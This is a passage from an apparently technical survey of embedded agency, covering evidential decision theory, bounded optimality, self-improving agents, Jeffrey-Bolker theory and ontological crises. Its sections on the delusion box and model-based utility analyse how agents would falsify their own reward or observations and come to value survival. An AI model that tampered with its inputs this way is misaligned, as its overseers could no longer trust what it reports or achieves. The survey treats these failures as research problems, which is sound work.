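The mutual information between policy and environment is zero if the prior treats them as independent, and positive otherwise. For example, if an agent and its opponent each either always cooperate or always defect, and the prior gives 0.45 to each matching pair and 0.05 to each mismatched pair, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A theorem states that it is always positive under a Solomonoff prior over universes. Such a prior also contains universes in which the pointwise mutual information of the individual policy and environment is arbitrarily large.

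The logarithm for a pair measures a possible gain in prediction. An agent that predicts with a mixture of universes has a total expected logarithmic loss of at most $-\log w(\pi,\nu)$ in the universe $(\pi,\nu)$. For an agent with separate mixtures over policies and environments, the bound is $-\log w(\pi)-\log w(\nu)$. The difference between the two bounds is the logarithm in the formula. These are only upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues give cases where both agents make identical predictions even when the prior is strongly coupled.

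The theorem also does not show that embedded agents will cooperate. The mutual information may be positive but tiny, and it may concern features unrelated to how an opponent chooses. The argument from program length has a similar weakness, because it compares one universe of copies with one universe of unrelated agents. There are vastly more universes of the second kind, and $\alpha$ depends on their combined weight. A long match between two complicated patterns of behaviour would be good evidence of a copy, since few independent policies would produce it. But mutual defection is such a simple pattern that $m_k$ may never get very small.

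### Where the universes come from

All these results assume a class of universes that contains its own planners. Meulemans and colleagues construct two such classes. The first extends the reflective-oracle approach from environments to universes. The second uses a new oracle, called a reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about a single mixture $\rho$ of all machines that consult that same oracle. As a result, $\rho$ predicts worlds containing agents that predict with $\rho$.

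The new oracle leaves out the probability that a machine produces no output, instead of assigning it arbitrarily to a symbol. But all agents must share one prior, and a machine can consult the oracle only a limited number of times for each symbol it writes. Agents that use this oracle can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

No computer can run either kind of agent exactly. A program can approximate the reflective oracle, but its early answers may be wrong, with no indication that they are. Wyeth and Hutter regard unbounded computation as the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and note that this limitation makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own reasoning. The theory does not cover agents that are smaller than their world, such as Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy.

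Despite the name, each universe is only a probability distribution over the actions and percepts of one agent, and the reward is a function of the percept. Two universes that differ only in something the agent never observes are the same hypothesis, so the agent cannot prefer one to the other. It therefore fails the third test of coherence, as AIXI does, and may still do best by tampering with its reward signal. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes further in making the agent part of the world. In its most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence.

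### The causal theorist's objection

Embedded Bayesian agents evaluate actions evidentially. In every universe they consider in the prisoner's dilemma above, the two players act independently in each round, given the history, and defecting yields a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The agent knows this but still cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that it is in one of the better universes. A causal theorist will say that the agent has confused learning that it is already in a good universe with choosing one.

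A causal agent in this framework would update its weights on percepts but not on its own actions, which would remove the link between its choice and its twin's. Meulemans and colleagues do not take this approach because evidential agents can reach forms of cooperation that causal agents cannot, and because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities, which do not easily yield the effects of interventions. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has constructed cases where causal evaluation leads to choices that are inconsistent over time. They set aside functional decision theory and the policy-evidential value of Everitt and colleagues, partly because both are hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

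The second reason explains why the theory is convenient but has no bearing on whether it is right. The first is stronger, since two evidential twins end up richer than two causal ones. But by the same standard, the parasite problem counts against evidential evaluation, and the definition of an embedded best response does not protect the agent from it. The agent would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so it misses some of the benefits of choosing a policy in advance.

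Learning can worsen the problems caused by the evidential link. As the self-model improves, the agent becomes nearly certain of its usual action, so it learns almost nothing new from taking that action. Its predictions for any other action are increasingly based on universes where it behaves abnormally. This is how the robot in the five-and-ten example came to associate the ten-dollar bill with a hardware fault. The grain of uncertainty guarantees that the agent has a prediction for every action, but that prediction may be bad.

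## When the program matters as well as the policy

All the methods so far evaluate policies, so they assign the same value to any two programs that implement the same policy. For an agent inside the world this can be a mistake, because running a program has physical effects besides its output. Programs with the same policy can differ in how much time and memory they use, how much heat they give off, and whether they crash when a stray particle flips a bit. People may also read the program and treat the agent differently because of what they find.

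Suppose two programs give the same correct answer to every question, but one takes 2 seconds and the other takes 7. An answer is worth 1 if it arrives before a deadline and 0 afterwards, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The probability of meeting the deadline, and therefore the expected utility, is 0.8 for the fast program and 0.3 for the slow one, although their input-output maps are identical.

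Counting the time of each output as part of the policy would fix this example, but not every other one. Suppose the interviewer from the earlier example, who can read source code, meets two applicants who would never steal in any situation and who always respond equally fast. One has a short program that she can check, and the other has a program too tangled for anyone to follow, so only the first gets the job. No description of their outputs, however detailed, explains the difference. The interviewer is not fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because she responds to more than the choices she expects applicants to make, but such an interviewer is plausible.

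### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed ranking programs instead of actions because computing the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. An agent could try to choose the best amount of thinking for each decision, but making that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

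They therefore fix a machine $M$ and ask which of the programs it can run, the set $\mathcal{L}_M$, has the best results:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\ \sum_{E}p(E)\,U\bigl(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l,M),E)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{Agent}(l,M)$ is the behaviour that results from running program $l$ on $M$, including doing nothing while it is still computing. The environment $E$ has probability $p(E)$, "effects" is the sequence of states that $E$ then goes through, and $U$ is the utility of that sequence. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it. Russell and Subramanian call the program with the highest expected utility bounded-optimal. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected tournament score against a given population of chess grandmasters,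 even if nobody knows which.

In one example, a machine can choose an action using three rules, which have expected payoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, and when it arrives, the machine uses the best rule it has finished. The 0.7 rule alone is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the 0.5 rule alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three in order is also worth 0.25, and the last rule never finishes in time. A single rule is always enough when the deadline is known, but a sequence can be better when it is uncertain. In a simulated mail sorter, the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% at six letters a minute on the same hardware.

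Ranking programs can also change what happens between players. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players without computational limits defect in every round of every equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine with fewer internal states than some exponential function of the number of rounds.

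Bounded optimality accounts for the missed deadline but not for the interviewer. It still places the machine $M$ outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can read the program, rewrite it or damage the hardware.

### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the outside machine in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then alter both, while an external device of unlimited power still runs the code. Then they let the environment run the code too. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the agent acts through the effects its bits have on the rest of the world and observes through the changes the world makes to those bits.

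What remains is a sequence $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ giving the agent's code and memory at each time step. Orseau and Ring call each $\pi_t$ a policy, but it is really a program with its data. Its value and the best initial program are

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible programs, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of programs before time $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including time $t$.
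- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$ next, given what the agent has been so far.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount at time $t$, as in AIXI's value formula.
- $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs at most $\tilde l$ bits long. The limit represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write, and without it the best initial program might be infinitely long. It applies only to $\pi_1$, so the agent may grow later.

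The value of a sequence is defined recursively as the average, over possible next programs, of the next step's discounted utility plus the value of the longer sequence. Suppose the utility is 1 at each step while the program is intact and 0 once it has broken, with discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from the second step. A program that survives each step with probability $s$ is then worth $s/(2-s)$. Suppose also that two programs implement the same policy, but one stores its code with error correction and survives each step with probability 0.9, while the other survives with probability 0.6. The first is worth about 0.82 and the second about 0.43.

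Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and all follow the same rule. The initial program is a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a chosen pattern inside it, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best initial square may have to detect and avoid them. Nothing in the square needs to represent the utility function. The agent may also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. After the first step, $\pi_t$ can then be read as the part of the world that the utility function scores, which may be all of it.

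An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions must count its own calculation among the causes of those consequences. Orseau and Ring do not have to say how it should do this, because their formula assigns a value to each initial program. The best program handles self-reference well to whatever extent the environment rewards doing so. The five-and-ten problem does not arise for the evaluator, because the evaluator is not one of the programs it compares.

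### What the formula leaves open

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more specific objection than Wyeth and Hutter, who doubt the model because it makes few assumptions. He objects that the formula depends entirely on $\rho$, but the theory doesn't say how to calculate $\rho$ or how observations would help to estimate it. He concludes that the theory can't be the basis for solving the problem of agents that evolve. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$.

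They suggest that programmers could use a universal prior like AIXI's and adjust it for everything the programmers know. The programmers' evidence then enters $\rho$ before they rank the programs, and any later learning happens inside the program they choose. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) works out one version. It replaces programs with "mind-states", which are detailed encodings of a brain at a moment, gives sequences of them a simplicity prior, and conditions only on the present state $a$. The weight that $a$ should give to the utility of another state $b$ is then, up to a constant factor, $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$, where $K(b\mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. The agent therefore cares most about states similar to its own, regardless of whose they are.

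This gives $\rho$ definite numbers, though no computer can calculate them exactly. But the result also depends on Leuenberger's choice of discount, which favours positions in the sequence that are simple to describe rather than early ones. So different ways of completing the theory can lead to very different values.

Hibbard is right that the formula is not a method for building agents. His complaint has less force against the formula as a definition of what it means for one program to have better consequences than another, since Savage's theory does not supply probabilities either. Wyeth and Hutter's doubt is harder to answer, because a theory of intelligence should also identify what good programs have in common. Orseau and Ring offer little on this, and one of their observations suggests that no general answer exists. If the environment can read the agent's code, then for every agent there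 is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. The best program therefore depends heavily on which environments are likely.

Hibbard proposes an agent that learns a model of itself. He first proves that an agent outside its environment never rewrites its policy if it has enough computing power and changes only for a strict improvement. Rewriting becomes worthwhile when resources are limited, but the agent cannot discover this by calculating future value in the usual way, because it would have to use its present resources to work out what it would conclude with greater ones. Hibbard's agent instead calculates how well it did over past periods and learns to predict such values from its actions. It can then learn that more computing power has been useful or that damage has made it do worse. This avoids circularity because the self-model is only approximate.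 However, the model's predictions are least reliable for an upgrade unlike any the agent has had before.

### Automata in the environment's state space

*The World Is Bigger!* makes the agent part of the environment's state and constrains the environment's dynamics. The environment must be able to simulate any algorithm, and every part of it must follow the same local rule. The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so its state two steps from now depends on the five-by-five block of cells around it. The agent is an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, made up of cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state.

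To predict the internal cells several steps ahead, you also need to know the cells around them. The paper proves that if these surrounding cells are exactly the automaton's input cells, the automaton is equivalent to an agent with a memory acting in a partly observed environment. The usual division between agent and environment therefore still works if every outside influence on the agent's internal state counts as an input. Being hit by a glider is then an input like any other, and the agent's response depends on the layout of its cells.

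The automaton is too small to carry out some policies, however good their consequences would be. With ten internal on-off cells, it has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must repeat a state within 1,024 steps, so it cannot wait 2,000 steps and then act for the first time.

*The World Is Bigger!* doesn't rank automata by a utility function that a designer supplies. It proposes a quantity called interactivity:

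$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(\text{next } T \text{ steps})-K(\text{next } T \text{ steps}\mid\text{past})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over those steps, either from nothing or from the record of its past. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but the past makes it predictable. The maximum interactivity depends on the automaton's capacity. In a version that replaces program length with prediction error, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In an experiment where networks observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained interactivity while networks with a common nonlinear component did not. Interactivity measures how well an agent keeps adapting, not whether the results are good. The paper speculates that an agent with high interactivity could also learn to pursue rewards, but evaluating the agent's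 consequences would still require a utility function.

### Ranking one's own successors

Orseau and Ring remark that only whoever writes $\pi_1$ makes a genuine choice. A programmer comparing small programs can treat each as an object with definite effects, and she does not have to predict her own reasoning. Ranking the programs is still not easy. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no procedure that always finishes can identify exactly which programs improve on a given one, unless the runs are bounded and there are finitely many candidates.

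An agent that is choosing its next version does have to reason about its own reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that departs from its default action only if it has a proof, in a formal system $T$, that the alternative has at least as much expected utility. Suppose the alternative is to install a successor that works the same way, with a default at least as good. Because the successor may act on a proof instead of taking its default action, the agent must show that whatever the successor proves is true before approving it. If both use the same consistent system $T$, Löb's theorem rules this out, so the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite in this way.

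Adding an axiom that $T$ is reliable makes $T$ inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what can go wrong with an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its unchanged successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it can wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. An agent that cannot trust its successor presses the button at once, so a solution has to allow safe rewrites without also allowing endless delay.

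One partial solution uses a series of systems, each able to prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh system can justify only seven rewrites. A better solution uses an infinite series in which each system can prove that the next is reliable, but only for claims of the form "at every time, this checkable condition holds". For example, the condition could be that the agent has not destroyed the world by that time. The claim that the button will eventually be pressed doesn't have this form, because no amount of waiting would refute it. If utilities are discounted and computable, the comparison between an action and the default can be written in the permitted form, so the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. Its proofs show only that each successor does at least as well as the default, whereas the formula of Orseau and Ring selects the best program.

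## Values over the world instead of over observations

Every ranking of policies or programs so far has used a utility function, but the functions score different things. AIXI's function scores rewards, an updateless agent's scores the execution histories of world programs, and Orseau and Ring's scores the agent's own code. The choice matters because an agent that predicts well will find the easiest way to raise the score, whether or not its designer intended it.

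Suppose a robot looks after a plant, which it sees through a camera. If we draw a boundary between the robot and the rest of the world, its utility function can depend on four kinds of thing:

- Actions: the robot values watering, so it keeps tipping the can even when the can is empty.
- Observations: it values pictures of a healthy plant, so it may tape a photograph of one over the lens.
- Internal states: it values having "the plant is healthy" in its memory, so it may write that there itself.
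- Environmental states: it values the plant's health, and none of these tricks helps the plant.

A utility function can also combine these, as when a person wants her friends to be well and also wants to feel happy. Behaviour alone rarely reveals what an agent values. A robot that hasn't discovered that it can cover the lens with a photograph will water the plant whether it values the plant or the picture. A robot that refuses to cover the lens may value the plant, or it may value pictures and assign very low utility to seeing a photograph approach. Both explanations fit its behaviour, though the first is simpler.

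For an embedded agent, the boundary between agent and world is only a convenience. A robot's camera and memory are physical objects, so its pictures and memories are states of the world too. A robot that values its pictures values one small part of the world, the part it can most easily control.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this kind of control by dividing the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", through which all the agent's observations pass. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program $d$ to the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that otherwise resemble AIXI:

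| Agent | What earns utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in the observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal has been reached | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be its probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Trying the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, so the agent uses the box if $p>1/(2-\bar r)$. For $\bar r=0.5$, the threshold is two-thirds.

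For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of the goal. If the box can display success in 2 steps and real success takes 10, the agent uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%. The prediction-seeking agent programs a sequence it can predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps looking at the real observations, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment and expect a learning version to behave similarly. They give informal arguments for most of these results instead of full proofs.

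They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent now gets the maximum reward as long as its program survives, so in a simplified case it behaves exactly like an agent that values only survival. It can falsify the reward and still receive accurate information about threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder problem because they must replace the observations they need to stay safe.

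According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau show that the same problem arises for other goals defined by observations. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Such an agent avoids the box but can still value the wrong thing. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot might let the plant die if its death would be more informative than its survival.

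### The picture and the plant

Suppose the robot knows it has a delusion box and is choosing between two plans for the coming month. If it waters the plant and leaves the camera alone, the plant survives with probability 0.9. If it programs the box to show a healthy plant and does nothing else, the plant survives with probability 0.2. One utility function gives 1 if the picture at the end of the month shows a healthy plant, and the other gives 1 if the plant is alive according to the robot's model.

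| Plan | Expected utility over observations | Expected utility over modelled states |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Program the box | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Seeing the healthy picture does not raise the 0.2 for a robot that remembers programming the box, because the box would show that picture whether or not the plant were alive.

A history contains the robot's actions as well as its observations, so a designer could still define utility over histories and give a low utility to any history in which the robot programs the box. However, she would have to know in advance which actions interfere with the observations, and decide how to value histories that stop.

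### Histories that may end

This question arises when Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function $u$ over histories. Because AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, the probabilities of a history's possible continuations may sum to less than the probability of the history itself. For example, a hypothesis might give a history $h$ a probability of 0.6 and its only two possible continuations 0.3 and 0.1, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

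If the missing 0.2 is the probability that the agent dies after $h$, the agent's utility function $u$ must assign a value to $h$ as a finished history. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the semimeasure then corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The value of a policy is the ordinary expected value of $u$ under that distribution.

If the missing 0.2 represents ignorance, the agent doesn't know how to divide it between the continuations. The first then has a probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and the second has the rest of the 0.6. Uncertainty represented by a set of distributions, with no weights among them, is called Knightian uncertainty. Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious rule that values a policy at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. This value equals the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive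 probabilities.

The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In the earlier example, the safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky one gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. We could also normalise, which here means ignoring the possibility that the rewards stop.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
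| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The figure is 4/3 because the lowest reward in this example is 1. Even in the worst case, the risky policy gets 2 at every step before the hypothesis stops making predictions and 1 at every step after that.

Under the ignorance reading, subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the value of both policies by 3, so the shift no longer affects their ranking. The ranking does depend on which rewards the agent considers possible. If the agent considers 0 possible, even though this environment never gives it, the worst case after a history breaks off is a reward of 0 forever, and the risky policy's value drops to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree whenever 0 is the smallest possible reward.

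Under the worst-case rule, if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below. The death reading can lose this property when rewards may be negative, but it allows a wider range of values. It can rank a finished history above or below all its continuations, whereas the worst-case rule always gives such a history the utility of its worst continuation.

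Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. The death reading also has a problem, because if the robot might be crushed while saving the plant, the utility of the history that ends there has to stand in for whatever happens to the plant afterwards.

### Computing utility from a learned model

A designer who cannot list every way of interfering with observations might let the agent discover them. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that the agent learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's states. He compares this to his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He evaluates his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, not what he currently sees.

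The agent first infers a model from its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

Here $q$ is a program that may make random choices and have hidden variables, $|q|$ is its length in bits, and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that it produces the observations in $h$, given the actions. Suppose the observations are 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives them a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and one that simulates a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the fair-coin program is even one bit shorter, the agent prefers it, because each extra bit halves a program's score.

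The agent then has to find what it values in the model. Its designer cannot refer to the model's variables, which do not exist yet, so she writes a specification, such as a description of a person and what it means for him to be healthy. The agent looks for the part of the model that matches. Once it has a match, it computes the utility of a history as

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

where $q$ is now the chosen model, $z$ is a possible history of its internal states, and $u_q$ scores the history and those states together. Finally, the agent plans in the usual way, by choosing the action with the highest expected discounted utility.

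In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has a true-or-false variable $s$ that is randomly reset every four steps. The agent sees $s$ unless it switches on a delusion box, which shows it whatever it chooses. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current value of $s$.

During a training period, the agent experiments with the box. If it switches the box on briefly and then off, the observation usually returns to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for $s$. The specification "the environment variable that is observed" then matches this variable instead of the observation.

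An agent that watches $s$ can predict its next value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, the agent has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In a second example, the agent values a variable that it has to infer rather than observe directly, and it avoids the box for the same reason.

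Hibbard presents these as examples and does not claim a general proof. He also notes that an agent in a deterministic environment no longer needs observations once its model is accurate. Such an agent would not need to avoid the box to protect its observations, but using the box would not raise its utility either.

### What still depends on the observation stream

The robot avoids the box only if its model distinguishes the plant from the picture. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

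The problem is worse than this comparison suggests. Most modelling errors eventually produce observations that the model did not predict, but this error can lead the agent to produce observations that confirm it. Suppose the robot has never touched its camera. A model that treats the picture and the plant as the same thing predicts the robot's history as well as a model that separates them, and it is shorter, so $\lambda(h)$ selects it. According to this model, programming the box to show a healthy plant makes the plant healthy. The robot does so, sees what it expected, and has no reason to revise the model. Hibbard's agent avoids this error only because it tries the box during training and switches it off again.

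Keeping several models would help. Suppose the robot gives probability $w$ to the model that separates plant and picture. With the earlier figures, watering is worth 0.9 under both models and programming the box is worth $0.2w+(1-w)$, so the robot waters the plant if $w$ is above 12.5%. The robot doesn't need to be sure of the right model, but it needs to give that model enough probability before it has direct evidence for it.

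The utility $u(h)$ still depends only on the history $h$. Two worlds in which the robot takes the same actions and sees the same pictures receive the same utility, even if the plant lives in one and dies in the other, because the formula averages over both possibilities. The robot can still value things that it will never see. Before leaving for good, it would set an irrigation timer, because its model predicts that the timer will keep the plant alive. It would do this even though its later observations would be the same without the timer.

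A more serious problem is that the agent cannot use evidence to choose between two models that give every history the same probability. The models' internal states may still differ, and the utility function depends on those states. The agent has to choose by program length. If the shortest program compresses the pictures in a way that leaves no variable for the plant, the specification has nothing to match. Hibbard accepts that specifications amount to prior assumptions about the environment, and that an agent that finds no match may fail or have to keep searching.

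Some parts of the world can work like a reward signal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* discusses agents that learn their utility function from people's values, and might therefore change people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes evaluating outcomes at one time using the values people have at another. If the agent uses the earlier values, changing the later ones is pointless, but somebody has to decide which time's values to use.

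Model-based utility thus removes only part of the dependence on a designated input channel. The values concern the plant, but the model still comes from one camera's pictures. If somebody copies the robot and puts the copy in another room, there are two histories, and the formula does not determine which one should be $h$.

### Values attached to propositions

Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which acts, states and consequences are all propositions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Unlike Savage's agent, an agent in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions of every kind, such as "the robot waters the plant", "it is raining" and "the plant is alive".

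Write $D(A)$ for the desirability of $A$, meaning how good the news would be that $A$ is true. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, and at least one of them has positive probability, then

$$D(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,D(A)+P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose "the robot waters the plant and the plant lives" has probability 0.45 and desirability 10, and "the robot waters the plant and the plant dies" has probability 0.05 and desirability 0. The desirability of watering is then 4.5/0.5 = 9. The agent can divide the first proposition into one where the plant flowers, with probability 0.15 and desirability 12, and one where it doesn't, with probability 0.30 and desirability 9. Their average, weighted by probability, is still 10, so watering is still worth 9.

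Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition that is not impossible can be split into more detailed ones, so no proposition describes a complete world. The agent evaluates its options without starting from the utilities of worlds.

The agent chooses by making true whichever available act has the highest desirability, which is evidential evaluation. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce, 1999) explains that Bolker's theorem gives evidential decision theory a foundation that the causal theory had long lacked. A theorem of this kind shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising an expected value. But evidential decision theory still has the problems of conditioning on acts, and the robot that prefers the five-dollar bill to the ten violates none of the axioms.

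Preferences also reveal less about beliefs than they do in Savage's theory. Suppose $A$ and $B$ cover all possibilities, each has a probability of 0.5, and their desirabilities are 1 and 0. Multiply the probability of every proposition by $0.8+0.4D$, where $D$ is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number. The new figures still obey the averaging rule and rank all propositions in the same order, but $A$ now has a probability of 0.6. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine whether it gives $A$ a probability of 0.5 or 0.6.

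Despite this, the theory has attracted philosophers who want a general framework. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) discuss a book in which Richard Bradley uses the theory to reorganise all of decision theory and asks whether expected utility theory demands too much of people.

### Can an agent do without utilities on complete worlds?

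In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, the possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, a utility function assigns each world a number, and a program can compute that function to any desired accuracy. If the agent values something like beauty, its utility function must then include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

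Demski proposes starting from the agent's viewpoint instead. The agent's beliefs and values concern whatever it can think about, so they can be about tables and chairs as directly as about quarks. It needs to evaluate events and keep those evaluations consistent with one another, but it never needs to evaluate a whole universe.

He also argues that requiring a computable utility function excludes some reasonable preferences. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can describe a world as a sequence of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. If the button is never pressed, a program that looks for the 1 never finishes, because no finite number of zeros shows that a 1 will not come later. The utility function is therefore not computable.

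The agent can still have a sensible expectation. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, and probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on that it will press it on days 1, 2, 3 and so on. After $n$ days without a press, its probability of ever pressing is $1/(1+2^n)$. Its expected utility falls from 0 at the start to −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. The agent therefore presses the button at once, which guarantees a utility of 10.

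Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the agent may update its expectations in any way that nobody can too easily exploit through bets. In this version, if waiting brings some benefit, the agent may wait forever while still believing that it will eventually press the button. Demski considers this belief coherent because it contradicts nothing the agent can prove, but he acknowledges that people might strongly object to such a system. The agent fails the tests of coherence used here because its choices make the belief they are based on false.

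Utility functions like this one are also discontinuous, meaning that a difference arbitrarily far in the future can change the utility by a large amount. Wyeth and Hutter require continuity because a best policy may not exist without it. In their example, an agent gets $1-1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at time $t$, and nothing if it never does. Whatever time it plans to act, acting one step later would be better. Demski's approach allows such preferences but does not provide a best policy for them.

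In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that an agent should not have to state its values in terms of fundamental physics, but argues that it can keep a utility function defined over large-scale things such as people or diamonds. She also doubts that expectations are much easier to compute than utilities. Suppose nature picks a program at random, and the button is pressed on day $n$ exactly if the program halts after $n$ steps. A computer can simulate any number of days, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed to any desired accuracy, because this would require solving the halting problem.

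Kosoy's example shows that moving from worlds to events does not, in general, remove the problem of computability. Demski's argument still refutes the narrower claim that a rational agent must assign utilities to complete worlds, since the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms describe agents that do not. But it does not explain how the agent's propositions connect to the world. If the robot treats "the plant is alive" as equivalent to "the picture shows a healthy plant", it will program the box however highly it values the plant. Kosoy objects that the theory does not specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or how observations should change their desirabilities. She proposes keeping a utility function but defining it over computations.

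## Keeping values fixed when the world model changes

An agent that values states of the world has to describe them in the terms of some model. The objects and states a model uses are its ontology. If the agent adopts a better model with a different ontology, its utility function may refer to things the new model does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. The agent's model might define temperature by the movement of atoms. A quantum model of the same room may have no variables for atoms, so the agent can't tell which of the new states are warm. Hibbard's agent, which computes utility from a learned model, has the same problem each time it learns a new model.

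### Matching two models

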